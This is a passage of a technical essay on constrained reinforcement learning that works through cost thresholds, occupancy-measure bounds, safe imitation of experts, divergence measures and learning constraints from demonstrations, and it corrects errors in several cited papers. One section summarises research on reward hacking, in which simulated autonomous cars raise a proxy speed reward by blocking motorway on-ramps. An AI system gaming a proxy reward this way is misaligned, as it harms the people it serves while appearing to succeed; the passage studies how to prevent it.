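A threshold below β cannot separate safe from unsafe behaviour, as two policies show for β = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and M = 1. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.08 on every step has a high-cost share of 100% but is feasible. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.05 on 94% of its steps and 1 on the other 6% has a high-cost share of only 6% but is infeasible, because its average cost is 0.107. Dufour proves more generally that if the threshold is below the mean, a non-negative variable with no upper limit can exceed the threshold with any probability strictly between 0 and 1. A maximum cost rules out only the smallest of these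 probabilities.

A designer can still use two thresholds. With β = 0.1 and M = 1, a policy that spends at most 5.3% of its time above a cost of 0.05 is certainly feasible, and one that spends more than 20% above a cost of 0.5 is certainly infeasible. If a policy meets neither condition, the designer has to calculate its expected cost or measure the share of time it spends above other cost levels.

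The two conditions meet when each step costs either 0 or M. Every threshold from 0 up to, but not including, M then picks out the same set H. The upper bound counted each low-cost step as τ, although its true cost is 0, and the lower bound counted each high-cost step as τ, although its true cost is M. With the true costs, the average is exactly Mm, and a policy is feasible if and only if

m ≤ β/M.

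For β = 0.1 and M = 1, the permitted share is 10%, almost twice the 5.3% that τ = 0.05 would give. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses costs of this kind for maintenance problems in which a system can tolerate only a limited expected number of visits to a hazardous region.

Costs that cluster near two levels come close to this ideal. If costs in the low-cost set lie between l₁ and l₂, and costs in H between h₁ and h₂, the same proof gives

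l₁ + (h₁−l₁)m ≤ (1−γ)J_C ≤ l₂ + (h₂−l₂)m.

Dufour proves an equivalent result for any event and its complement. Suppose ordinary steps cost at most 0.01 and collisions cost between 0.8 and 1. With a per-step budget of 0.1, a policy is certainly feasible if collisions make up at most 9.1% of its steps, and certainly infeasible if they make up more than 12.5%. The set of collisions gives both conditions because the designer knows separate cost bounds for collisions and ordinary steps, not just τ and M.

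### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold permits a larger share, as the table above shows, but it also puts more pairs into H. The best choice depends on the cost of ordinary steps. If they cost nothing, τ = 0 is the natural threshold. If every step costs at least 0.02 because the machine wears out, τ = 0 puts every pair in H, and no policy meets the condition. Raising τ to 0.02 keeps the routine steps out of H, and the remaining budget permits a share of 0.08/0.98, or 8.2%, for steps that cost more.

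To check an existing policy, one can calculate τ + (M−τ)m for several thresholds τ and keep the smallest result. If costs take a limited number of values, only those values and 0 are worth trying, because H stays the same between two neighbouring values and raising τ there only increases the amount counted for each low-cost step.

Consider a robot among hazards whose cost rises towards the centre. It spends 80% of its discounted time outside the hazards at no cost, 15% near an edge at a cost of 0.1, 4% further in at 0.5 and 1% at a centre at 1. Its average cost is 0.015 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.045, less than half of a per-step budget of 0.1. A single threshold nevertheless fails to prove that the robot is feasible:

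| Threshold τ | High-cost share m | Upper bound on average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.505 |

With τ = 0, the bound assigns the same cost to touching the edge of a hazard as to crossing its centre. Raising τ to 0.1 makes the bound assign all time outside the hazards the cost of being at an edge.

For the necessary condition, the best threshold τ is just below the cost of the event being bounded. A step at the centre of a hazard costs 1, so letting τ approach 1 from below shows that a feasible robot can spend at most 10% of its time at hazard centres. A threshold of 0.5 would give a weaker bound of 20%, because it allows for steps that cost little more than 0.5.

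### From several thresholds to the exact cost

Measuring the share at several levels removes much of the error. Let m(t) be the share of time in which the cost exceeds t, and choose levels 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tₙ = M. Rounding every cost up to the next level can only increase the average. A step that costs more than tₖ adds the difference tₖ₊₁ − tₖ to the rounded total, so

(1−γ)J_C ≤ Σₖ (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ) m(tₖ).

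For the robot among hazards, thresholds of 0 and 0.1 give a bound of 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065. This proves it feasible, although neither threshold could do so alone. Adding a third threshold at 0.5 gives 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.045, which is the exact average because every cost now equals one of the levels.

Rounding down instead replaces m(tₖ) with m(tₖ₊₁) and gives a lower bound. With n equal intervals, the two bounds differ by M × m(0)/n. For a robot that spends 20% of its time in hazards with M = 1, ten intervals therefore determine its average cost to within 0.02, whatever its costs are inside the hazards.

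As the intervals shrink, both bounds approach the exact formula

**(1−γ)J_C(π) = ∫₀ᴹ d_π(c > t) dt.**

The formula has a direct proof. For a pair with cost c(s,a), the indicator of c(s,a) > t equals 1 for t from 0 up to c(s,a) and 0 from there on, so its integral over t ≥ 0 is c(s,a). Averaging over all pairs and exchanging the sum and the integral gives the formula. Dufour proves it for any non-negative variable with a finite mean.

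The two original bounds also follow from the formula. The average cost is the area under the curve of m(t) against t, and the curve never rises as t increases. Its height is at most 1 to the left of τ and at most m(τ) to the right, so the area is at most τ + (M−τ)m(τ). A rectangle of width τ and height m(τ) fits under the curve, so the area is at least τm(τ).

Caps at several cost levels can also replace a cost budget in a designer's instructions. If each share m(tₖ) has a cap uₖ, and Σₖ (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)uₖ is at most β, every policy that respects the caps is feasible. For β = 0.1 and M = 1, the caps could allow 40% of the time in any hazard, 10% at a cost above 0.1 and 4% at a cost above 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.1. Each cap is a linear inequality in the visit frequencies, so all three can be added to the linear program. They rule out some feasible policies, including one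 that spends half its time at hazard edges and the rest outside hazards, with an average cost of 0.05.

*Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) drops the cost function and instead places upper and lower limits on how often the agent visits each state. These limits have a clear physical meaning, such as the density of vehicles in an area, and the designer doesn't have to spend time tuning costs. This is an advantage when the requirement is itself a limit on visits. But to guarantee a budget for damage that varies in severity, the designer still has to know how costly the states are when setting the limits.

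### Capping each pair separately

Separate limits can add up to more than the total budget, so their sum must be checked. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) omits this check in an argument in Appendix G.1, given as background to a method that steers a pretrained agent towards situations it is likely to visit often.

The argument begins with a similar split at a cost threshold. Costs equal to the threshold go into the high-cost set, which makes no difference here. In the notation used above, Han and colleagues require τ ≤ (1−γ)b = β, which the sufficient condition also requires. They use the unnormalised occupancy ρ, which sums to 1/(1−γ). They define α as the fraction of all state-action pairs in the low-cost set, counting each pair once regardless of how often the policy visits it.

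With N pairs in total, their central inequality amounts to

J_C − b ≤ (1/N) Σ_low (ρτ − b) + (1/N) Σ_H (ρM − b).

The right-hand side is at most zero if ρ ≤ b/τ for every low-cost pair and ρ ≤ b/M for every high-cost pair. Han and colleagues impose these caps and conclude that J_C ≤ b. They also require ρ ≥ b/M for every low-cost pair, although the inequality holds without this condition.

The error is the factor 1/N. Expected cost is the sum of ρ(s,a)c(s,a) over all pairs, but the argument replaces this sum with a uniform average. The caps only keep each pair's contribution ρ(s,a)c(s,a) within the entire budget b, so the total over N pairs could be as high as Nb.

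For example, a robot drives around a ring of five places, starting at a random one and moving to the next at every step. Let γ = 0.9, b = 2, M = 1 and τ = 0.1. The effective horizon is 10 and the robot visits the five places equally often, so ρ = 2 for each. One place has cost 0 and the other four have cost 1.

- For the four costly places, the cap is b/M = 2, and ρ = 2 meets it.
- For the free place, ρ must lie between b/M = 2 and b/τ = 20, and it does.

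Every stated cap therefore holds, but the expected cost is 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, four times the budget of 2. The argument doesn't reveal this violation because it uses the uniform average, 8/5 = 1.6, which is below the budget.

Whether the robot meets caps on individual pairs also depends on how finely the map is divided. If the four costly places were a single state, its occupancy would be 8, which breaks the cap of 2. Dividing that state into four cells removes the violation, even though the robot drives the same way.

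The central inequality is correct if ρ is read as a density relative to the uniform distribution, which is possible in a continuous space, because a uniform average of ρ times cost then equals expected cost. In the ring, such a density would be five times as large, or 10 at each place, and would violate the cap of 2. Han and colleagues do assume a continuous occupancy measure in this passage, but they define ρ as the sum of the discounted probabilities of being at a given pair, and with that definition expected cost is a sum.

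The appendix also reverses an inequality. It states that b/τ ≤ 1/(1−γ), but dividing the assumption τ ≤ (1−γ)b by τ(1−γ) gives b/τ ≥ 1/(1−γ). In the ring, b/τ is 20 and 1/(1−γ) is 10. The error is harmless in finite problems because the occupancy of a single pair cannot exceed the total of 1/(1−γ), so every low-cost pair satisfies ρ ≤ b/τ. The counterexample does not depend on the error either. With τ = 0.2, both quantities equal 10, so the printed inequality holds, and the expected cost is still 8.

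The error does matter for densities, whose uniform average must be 1/(1−γ). If they were at most 1/(1−γ) everywhere and at most b/M in H, their average would be too small whenever the budget is tight enough that b/M < 1/(1−γ), so no policy could meet the printed conditions.

### Capping the total share

The repair is to cap the sum of the occupancies in H. Let R be that sum, so that R = m/(1−γ). The policy's remaining occupancy, 1/(1−γ) − R, is in the low-cost set, and therefore

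J_C ≤ τ(1/(1−γ) − R) + MR.

This is at most b when R ≤ (b − τ/(1−γ))/(M−τ). Multiplying both sides by (1−γ) again gives the sufficient condition m ≤ (β−τ)/(M−τ). The assumption τ ≤ β ensures that the permitted share is not negative. Low-cost pairs need no caps.

In the ring, β = 0.2 and the permitted share is 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. The robot fails the test because it spends 80% of its time in the costly places. If the designer uses the free place's exact cost of 0, the permitted share rises to 20%, which is the true limit.

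Caps on individual pairs or states, such as those De Cooman and Suykens write into the linear program, can still work if the caps for H add up to no more than the permitted total. In the ring, each costly place could have a cap of 2.8% of the robot's time. But a policy that could reach only one of the four places would then be limited to 2.8%, even though 11.1% would be safe. A single inequality for the sum avoids this unnecessary limit and gives the same answer however finely the map is divided. It is also equivalent to requiring a minimum share of time in the low-cost set, here 88.9%.

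### A feasible expert may visit the high-cost set often

Han and colleagues also argue the converse, that expert policies in the training data should have low occupancy in the high-cost set because they would otherwise break the constraint. This does not follow when τ ≤ β. In a problem with the same γ, b, M and τ as the ring, an expert that incurs a cost of 0.15 on every step has an expected cost of 1.5 and is feasible. All of its steps cost more than 0.1, so its high-cost share is 100%. Markov's inequality gives only m ≤ 0.2/0.1 = 2, which does not restrict m because a share cannot exceed 1.

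The inference is valid when the threshold is above the per-step budget. With β = 0.2, a feasible expert can spend at most 40% of its discounted time above a cost of 0.5 and at most 25% above a cost of 0.8. The inference is also valid when steps cost either 0 or 1, as they do by default in the hazard tasks of Safety Gym. A feasible expert must then keep its hazard share within β, whichever threshold defines H. With graded costs and a threshold below β, feasibility does not imply that the expert's high-cost share is small, so a designer who wants to copy the expert and rely on the sufficient condition has to measure that share.

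## When copying a safe expert keeps the constraint

A designer may not know a task's costs but may know an expert who already does it safely. Expected cost depends on a policy only through its visit frequencies, so if the expert satisfies the cost constraint, any policy with the same frequencies does too.

### An exact copy

Let π_E be the expert's policy and d_E its occupancy measure. If d_π = d_E, then

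J_C(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ d_π c = (1/(1−γ)) Σ d_E c = J_C(π_E)

for every cost function c. The designer needs neither the costs nor the budget, and the result covers any number of constraints at once. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, start from this idea: the copy visits high-cost pairs as often as the expert does, so it pays the same for them.

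The expert may use memory, as a human would. Its visit frequencies still satisfy the flow equations, because deriving those equations requires only the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Dividing the frequency of each state-action pair by the total for its state therefore gives a memoryless policy with the same visit frequencies and expected cost, although the risk in a single episode may differ.

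The equality requires the expert and the copy to face the same transition probabilities, starting distribution and costs. Their visit frequencies must also be calculated with the discount factor used in the constraint. The shortcut robot takes eight detours, then the shortcut, and repeats. It spends 10% of its time in the crowded state in the long run, but only 9.6% of its discounted time at γ = 0.99, because its first visit comes late. A memoryless copy that matches the long-run share takes the shortcut with probability 1/9, and its discounted share is 9.9%. If the budget equals the expert's expected discounted cost, this copy exceeds it.

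The recorded state must also contain everything that the cost depends on. Suppose a delivery robot's state includes its location but not whether the town square is crowded, which it is half the time, and each step in the square costs 1 when it is crowded and 0 otherwise. An expert who looks ahead and enters only when the square is empty spends 10% of the time there and incurs no cost. A copy with the same recorded frequencies may cross at times unrelated to crowding, and then its expected cost is 0.05 per step, or a discounted total of 5 at γ = 0.99.

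### A close copy

A learned policy rarely matches the expert exactly. The difference in expected cost is

J_C(π) − J_C(π_E) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ (d_π − d_E) c.

Let A be the set of pairs that the copy visits more often than the expert. Outside A, no term is positive, since costs are never negative. Inside A, each cost is at most M, so the sum is at most M times d_π(A) − d_E(A). No other set gives a larger difference in probability, so this difference is the total variation, and

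**J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_E) + M·TV(d_π, d_E)/(1−γ).**

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves the same inequality with twice the constant, because it allows negative rewards.

The copy is therefore feasible if this increase fits into the expert's *slack*, the budget minus the expert's expected cost:

TV ≤ (1−γ)(b − J_C(π_E))/M.

With γ = 0.99, M = 1, a budget of 10 and an expert cost of 6, the slack is 4 and TV can be at most 0.04. With M = 10, it can be at most 0.004. The bound is exact if the copy differs from the expert only by visiting pairs with cost 0 less often and pairs with cost M more often.

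An expert trained to maximise reward often uses the whole budget, as the shortcut robot did, so even a small error in copying it can break the constraint. A designer who trains the expert can leave slack by giving it a smaller budget, for example 6 when the real limit is 10, but this gives up some reward.

If the designer knows only how often the expert enters the high-cost set H, a similar argument works. TV limits the difference in probability for every set, including H, so

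**m_π ≤ m_E + TV.**

The copy is guaranteed to be feasible if m_E + TV is at most (β−τ)/(M−τ). For β = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and M = 1, this limit is about 0.053. If the expert's measured high-cost share m_E is 0.02, the guarantee holds for a TV of up to about 0.033.

### Similar actions can lead to different places

Actions are easier to compare than visit frequencies. *Behavioural cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats demonstrations as examples of the right action in each state and trains a policy to predict those actions. Let ε be the *average action TV*, which is the TV between the expert's and the learned policy's action probabilities in a state, averaged over the states the expert visits.

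To see what ε implies for visits, run the expert and the copy side by side from the same start and let them choose the same action whenever their probabilities allow. In a given state they then choose differently with probability equal to the action TV there. Until that happens they stay together. A first disagreement at step k can affect that step and every later one, and the weights (1−γ)(γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + …) add up to γᵏ. Adding γᵏ times the expected action TV at step k over all steps gives ε/(1−γ), so

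TV(d_π, d_E) ≤ ε/(1−γ)  and  **J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_E) + Mε/(1−γ)².**

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) use matrix algebra to prove the corresponding limit for visits to states, and Xu and colleagues extend it to state-action pairs. The horizon enters this limit twice, because a mistake can have lasting effects and because cost adds up over time. With M = 1 and a slack of 4, ε can be at most 0.0004, or one choice in 2,500 that differs from the expert's.

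A three-state task from Xu and colleagues, restated here with costs, nearly reaches this limit. The first action leads either to a safe state or to a state that costs 1 per step, and the agent stays in whichever state it reaches. The expert picks the safe branch with probability 0.9 and the copy with probability 0.85. At γ = 0.99 the expert's cost is 9.9 and the copy's is 14.85, so only the expert meets a budget of 10. The policies differ by 0.05 at the first step and nowhere else. That step accounts for 1% of the discounted time, so ε is 0.0005. The bound on the cost increase is 5, and the actual increase is 4.95.

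Mistakes add less cost in tasks where the agent recovers quickly. The delivery robot is back at the depot two steps after any choice. If the expert heads for the square with probability 0.2 and the copy does so with probability 0.6, ε is 0.201. The action bound then allows cost to increase by 2,010, but the true increase is 19.9, and no policy can cost more than 100.

Achiam and colleagues obtain a sharper bound by accounting for how much each action affects cost. The *cost advantage* of an action is the extra expected cost of taking it once and following the original policy afterward. Their bound is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visits, divided by (1−γ), plus a correction that grows with both the action TV and the largest expected advantage in any state. If the delivery robot's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.201, this bound on the cost increase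 is 0.06, compared with 5 for the simpler bound and a true increase of 0.05. However, someone who copies an expert because the costs are unknown cannot compute advantages.

Even with known costs, the worst-case bound can be very loose. Achiam and colleagues use their bound to limit how far a policy in training can overshoot its budget at each update. With the discount factor of 0.995 and the step size from their experiments, the bound allows an overshoot of about 5,600 times the largest expected advantage. They acknowledge that updates with a full guarantee would be too small to be practical.

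Papadopoulos and Vouros define their goal in terms of occupancy, but in training they penalise action differences in the expert's states instead. The bound for their method therefore still grows with the square of the horizon. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) compares visits. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the copy's state-action pairs from the expert's, and trains the policy to make them harder to distinguish. Unlike behavioural cloning, GAIL requires interaction with the environment. In three simulated locomotion tasks with three expert trajectories each, Xu and colleagues found that behavioural cloning fell behind GAIL as the horizon grew. With many demonstrations, behavioural cloning was competitive because its action errors became very small.

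### Which divergence to limit

Few training methods use TV directly, and many instead minimise the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2). For the slack of 4 and M = 1, the KL divergence between occupancy measures may then be at most 0.0032, and the average KL divergence between action probabilities at most 0.00000032.

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives one bound based on the KL divergence between action probabilities and another based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL, and GAIL minimises it when its discriminator is perfect. Both bounds assume rewards between 0 and a maximum, so they apply unchanged to costs. In the three-state task above, the action bound on the increase is 74 and the occupancy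 bound is 7.6, while the true increase is 4.95. With a slack of 4 and M = 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence may be at most 0.0008.

The order of the two distributions matters. KL(d_π‖d_E) is infinite if the copy ever visits a pair that the expert never visits, so any finite limit keeps the copy inside the expert's support. KL(d_E‖d_π) is infinite only if the copy never visits a pair that the expert visits. Suppose the copy spends 1% of its time on pairs the expert never visits and otherwise keeps the expert's proportions. Then KL(d_E‖d_π) is only 0.01, but if those pairs cost 100 per step, expected cost can still rise by almost 100.

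A copy can stay inside the expert's support and still violate the constraint. If the expert spends 1% of the time in a hazard, the hazard is in the support, and a copy could spend half its time there.

The *chi-squared divergence* controls rare events more tightly. It is

χ² = Σ (d_π − d_E)²/d_E,

so extra time on a pair counts for more if the expert seldom visits it. To bound the high-cost share, let 1_H be 1 for pairs in H and 0 elsewhere. Since the differences d_π − d_E add up to zero,

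m_π − m_E = Σ (d_π − d_E)(1_H − m_E) = Σ [(d_π − d_E)/√d_E] · [√d_E (1_H − m_E)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that such a sum is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The first sum of squares is χ², and the second is the variance of 1_H under the expert, m_E(1−m_E). Hence

**|m_π − m_E| ≤ √(χ²·m_E(1−m_E)).**

If the expert's high-cost share is 0.1% and χ² is 0.1, the copy's share is at most 1.1%. The table compares this bound with those obtained by limiting the other measures to 0.1. The KL figures hold because merging all of H into one outcome, and everything else into another, cannot increase the divergence.

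| Measure limited to 0.1 | Largest possible m_π if m_E = 0.1% | Can the copy leave the expert's support? |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 10.1% | Yes |
| KL(d_E‖d_π) | 10.0% | Yes |
| KL(d_π‖d_E) | 3.7% | No |
| χ² | 1.1% | No |

A limit of 0.1 on χ² is stricter than the same limit on KL(d_π‖d_E), which explains part of the gap between the last two rows. But the χ² limit permits a TV of up to 0.158, so the copy's ordinary behaviour can differ from the expert's more than a TV limit of 0.1 would allow, while hazards the expert rarely visits remain rare for the copy.

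The same proof works for cost itself, with c in place of 1_H. It shows that the average cost per step changes by at most σ_E√χ², where σ_E is the standard deviation of cost under the expert's occupancy. This version doesn't need M. In the example with an expert cost of 6 and a budget of 10, if each step costs 0 or 1, then σ_E is 0.237 and the copy is feasible whenever χ² is at most 0.028.

The KL divergence from the expert to the copy gives the weakest protection but is the easiest to estimate from demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that a learner with samples but no access to the expert's policy can compute the KL divergence only in this direction. The KL divergence from the copy to the expert and the χ² divergence both require an estimate of how likely the expert was to take the action the copy just took.

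### Occupancy limits against reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply the chi-squared argument to the related problem of *reward hacking*. Designers often train on a *proxy* reward because they cannot write down the true one. Reward hacking occurs when the resulting policy earns less true reward than the *base policy* they started from. In the paper's traffic simulation, autonomous cars learn to raise average speed by blocking the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

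The base policy plays the part of the safe expert, and the true reward is the unknown quantity. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation κ over the pairs the base policy visits. If the new policy stays within the base policy's support, then

true gain ≥ (1/κ)(proxy gain − √((1−κ²)χ²)),

where the gains are changes in average reward per step, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The proof scales both rewards to variance 1, subtracts κ times the true reward from the proxy, and applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder, whose variance is 1−κ². With κ = 0.8 and χ² = 0.1, a proxy gain above 0.19 standard deviations proves that the true reward has risen.

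They also prove that almost all penalties on action differences fail to give a lower bound of this kind. (The action bound for cost relies on a known maximum M, which their theorem does not use.) In their simulation of an insulin controller, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions similar to the base policy's, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

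Laidlaw and colleagues penalise χ² in training by estimating the ratio of the two occupancies with a discriminator, as in GAIL. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
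| Proxy, action KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, occupancy KL penalty | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, occupancy χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalties in the table cover state-action pairs. In traffic, a χ² penalty on states alone did worse (−2.18) than the action penalties. The glucose results fit the theory best, because the action penalty did not improve on the base policy while the occupancy penalties closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess. But occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

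Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model to answer prompts. Each answer counts as a single step with no future states, so action and occupancy penalties are the same. The model trained with the χ² penalty scored 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the usual KL penalty and 16.37 for the base policy.

### Matching averages of features

Matching every visit frequency is more than the constraint requires. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of d measurable *features*, such as whether a car is speeding or is too close to another:

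c(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + … + w_d f_d(s,a).

If f̄ᵢ(π) is the average of feature i under d_π, then

(1−γ)J_C(π) = w₁f̄₁(π) + … + w_d f̄_d(π).

A policy that matches the expert's d feature averages has the same expected cost as the expert, whatever the weights are. If the averages don't match exactly, the expected cost per step differs by at most the sum of the absolute errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Matching the occupancy measure is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

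Two policies can match in their features even if they visit none of the same states. For example, a driver who always turns left and one who always turns right may speed equally often. If only speeding incurs a cost, they are equally safe.

A copy that matches a safe expert's feature averages can still violate the constraint if the features omit what makes a step costly. Suppose an expert drives fast half the time and is near pedestrians the other half. A copy that drives fast near pedestrians half the time, and slowly on an empty road the rest, matches both averages. If only the combination is dangerous, at a cost of 1 per step, the expert's average cost is 0 and the copy's is 0.5. A third feature for "fast and near pedestrians" would prevent this.

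A weak discriminator can leave the same kind of mistake undetected. Xu and colleagues note that a discriminator limited to constant functions could not distinguish any two policies. Their guarantee for GAIL therefore requires that the true reward can be written as a weighted sum of functions available to the discriminator, plus a constant. A safety guarantee requires the same of the cost.

### Learning from several safe demonstrators

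A copy of one expert can do only what that expert did. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines demonstrators who pursue different goals under the same constraints, such as drivers with different routes. Its method, CoCoRL, does not need to be given the goals, costs or budgets, but it assumes that every demonstrator satisfies the constraints and that the costs are linear in known features.

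Treat each demonstrator's feature averages as a point in d-dimensional space. The *convex hull* of these points contains all their weighted averages, with weights λᵢ that are non-negative and sum to 1. If a policy's feature averages lie in the hull, linearity gives

J_C(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ J_C(πᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ b = b,

so it is feasible. The argument applies to each constraint separately, so nobody needs to know how many there are. With a single demonstrator the hull is one point, and the condition reduces to matching that demonstrator's features.

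For example, suppose one driver speeds 18% of the time and follows too closely 4% of the time, while another speeds 2% of the time and follows too closely 16% of the time. A policy that does each 10% of the time lies halfway between them, so it is guaranteed to be feasible. A policy that speeds 2% of the time and follows too closely 4% of the time lies outside the hull, so it has no such guarantee, even though it seems safer than either driver.

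Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the convex hull is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. The hull is the solution set of a system of linear inequalities, and those inequalities could be the true constraints. If they were, the demonstrations would look the same, but every policy outside the hull would be infeasible. In the driving example, a hidden rule might require a minimum amount of speeding. A designer who knows that the features can only do harm can rule out such a rule, because all the weights must then be non-negative. In that case, any policy whose feature averages are no higher than those of some point in the hull is also feasible, including the one with 2% and 4%.

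The inequalities that describe the hull become the constraints of a new CMDP. A standard algorithm can then maximise any new reward within them, so drivers who only turned left or right can supply constraints for driving straight on. The reward achievable under these constraints depends on how varied the demonstrators are. If rewards are linear in the features and each demonstrator is optimal for a goal drawn from the same distribution as the new goals, the loss in reward shrinks to zero as demonstrators are added. Guaranteeing a small loss can take many demonstrators. For a safe set with ten corners, the formula from Lindner and colleagues requires about 1,060 to guarantee that the chance of any loss is at most 5%.

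### How many trajectories each demonstrator needs

In practice, the feature averages are estimates from a limited number of trajectories. Lindner and colleagues state that with N demonstrators, K constraints and costs between 0 and 1, a policy in the estimated hull exceeds no budget by more than η, except with probability δ, if each demonstrator supplies more than

d·log(KN/δ)/(2η²(1−γ))

trajectories. This number is too small when the horizon is long. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value and involves the square of the range of each trajectory's cost. The range is not squared in the proof. The total cost of a trajectory lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the correct condition is

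log(KN/δ)/(2η²(1−γ)²).

With one feature, one constraint, one demonstrator, γ = 0.99, η = 1 and δ = 5%, the original formula gives 150 trajectories and the corrected one gives about 15,000. A simple example shows that 150 can be too few. If a fair coin flip at the first step decides whether all later steps cost 1 or all cost 0, the average over 150 trajectories overestimates the expected cost by more than 1 about 40% of the time. The squared horizon also appears in the results that Xu and colleagues cite for an earlier method of matching feature averages.

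The error affects how much data is needed but doesn't change the proof that the exact hull is safe. Lindner and colleagues also describe a more cautious construction that keeps only points in the hull for every plausible value of the averages. This removes the tolerance η, but it requires a lot of computation in many dimensions, and the safe set may be empty when there is little data.

### Why an inferred reward can be unsafe

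A common alternative is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal and then trains a new policy on it. Lindner and colleagues show with an example how this can break a constraint. Their example has one state and two actions, each with its own type of cost. Neither action may be used more than half the time, so the only feasible policy is a fair coin toss. A reward that makes the coin toss optimal must be the same for both actions, but then always choosing the first action is also optimal, even though it breaks a constraint. The shortcut robot had the same problem, even with the correct penalty.

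Learning one penalty from several tasks does not solve this. Suppose the two actions earn equal rewards in one task, while in another the second action earns 1 more. For the coin toss to be optimal in both tasks, the penalties for the two actions would have to be equal in the first task and differ by 1 in the second, so no single penalty works for both. The penalty needed per unit of cost depends on what the agent can gain by incurring that cost, so it changes with the task even if the constraint stays the same.

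One can also infer the costs from an expert's behaviour. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) shows that this behaviour generally fits many cost functions, and recovers the whole set instead of picking one. It assumes that the reward is known and, if the budget is above zero, that the expert never randomises. The second assumption excludes many of the best policies under a cost budget.

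### Gridworlds and driving

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells, 10 cells with limits on how often the agent may visit them, and four constraints. They solved the grids exactly with linear programs and repeated each test with 100 random seeds. CoCoRL always returned feasible policies and approached the best feasible reward as it received more demonstrations. No method based on inverse reinforcement learning was reliably safe, not even one that knew the demonstrators' rewards.

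The researchers also compared CoCoRL with perfect imitation, which stores the demonstrators' policies and picks the best one for each new reward. On the original grid the two performed identically, as expected for linear rewards, because a linear reward is always maximized at a corner of the hull and each corner corresponds to a demonstrator. The researchers then changed the dynamics so that the agent, which had moved at random 20% of the time during the demonstrations, always moved as intended. The stored policies now visited cells at different rates and broke constraints. CoCoRL stayed safe because it limits the feature averages and finds a new policy that meets those limits under the new dynamics.

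The second test used a simulated four-way intersection. The constraints allowed speeding on at most 20% of steps, following too closely on 20%, collisions on 5% and leaving the road on 10%. CoCoRL's policies stayed within these limits in all three settings: the original task, a new task that required driving straight when the demonstrations showed only turns, and an intersection with more aggressive drivers. With about 200 demonstrations, they also earned high rewards. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, since crashes also reduced their reward, but they broke the limits on speeding and following too closely. Perfect imitation did better than CoCoRL on the original task but much worse on the new one, and it was unsafe among aggressive drivers.

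Two choices made the driving test easier. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, which happened mostly with few demonstrations, CoCoRL fell back on a policy that kept the car still before the intersection and earned no reward. Some of its safe results therefore come from cars that never crossed, although Lindner and colleagues report that every policy found inside the hull was also feasible. They also gave the method exactly the four features that the true constraints used. On a real road, someone would have to choose those features without knowing the constraints, and a hull built without a relevant feature would offer no protection.

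## What scarce data and changed dynamics do to the bound

The proofs so far use a policy's true occupancy measure. An engineer has only an estimate of it, and the measure changes when the environment's dynamics change, for example when rain makes a robot's wheels slip. Either the estimation error or the change in dynamics can make an infeasible policy look feasible.

### Ruling out rare visits

Stopping a run with probability 1−γ at each step gives one draw from d_π, and each restart gives another independent draw. With γ = 0.99, a draw takes 100 steps on average.

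If the true high-cost share is m, then n draws all miss the high-cost set H with probability (1−m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that m is at most 0.0005, the engineer needs enough draws to bring this probability down to 5% at m = 0.0005:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 6,000.

That means driving about 600,000 steps without recording a high-cost visit. A share this small matters when a single step can have a very high cost. This share guarantees feasibility when β = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and M = 100.

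Good policies often fail this test. A policy with a true share of 0.0001, a fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of at least one recorded visit in 6,000 draws. If there is one visit, the engineer needs about 9,500 draws to reach the same conclusion. The engineer also has to fix the number of draws in advance, because anyone who keeps sampling until the policy passes will approve bad policies more than 5% of the time.

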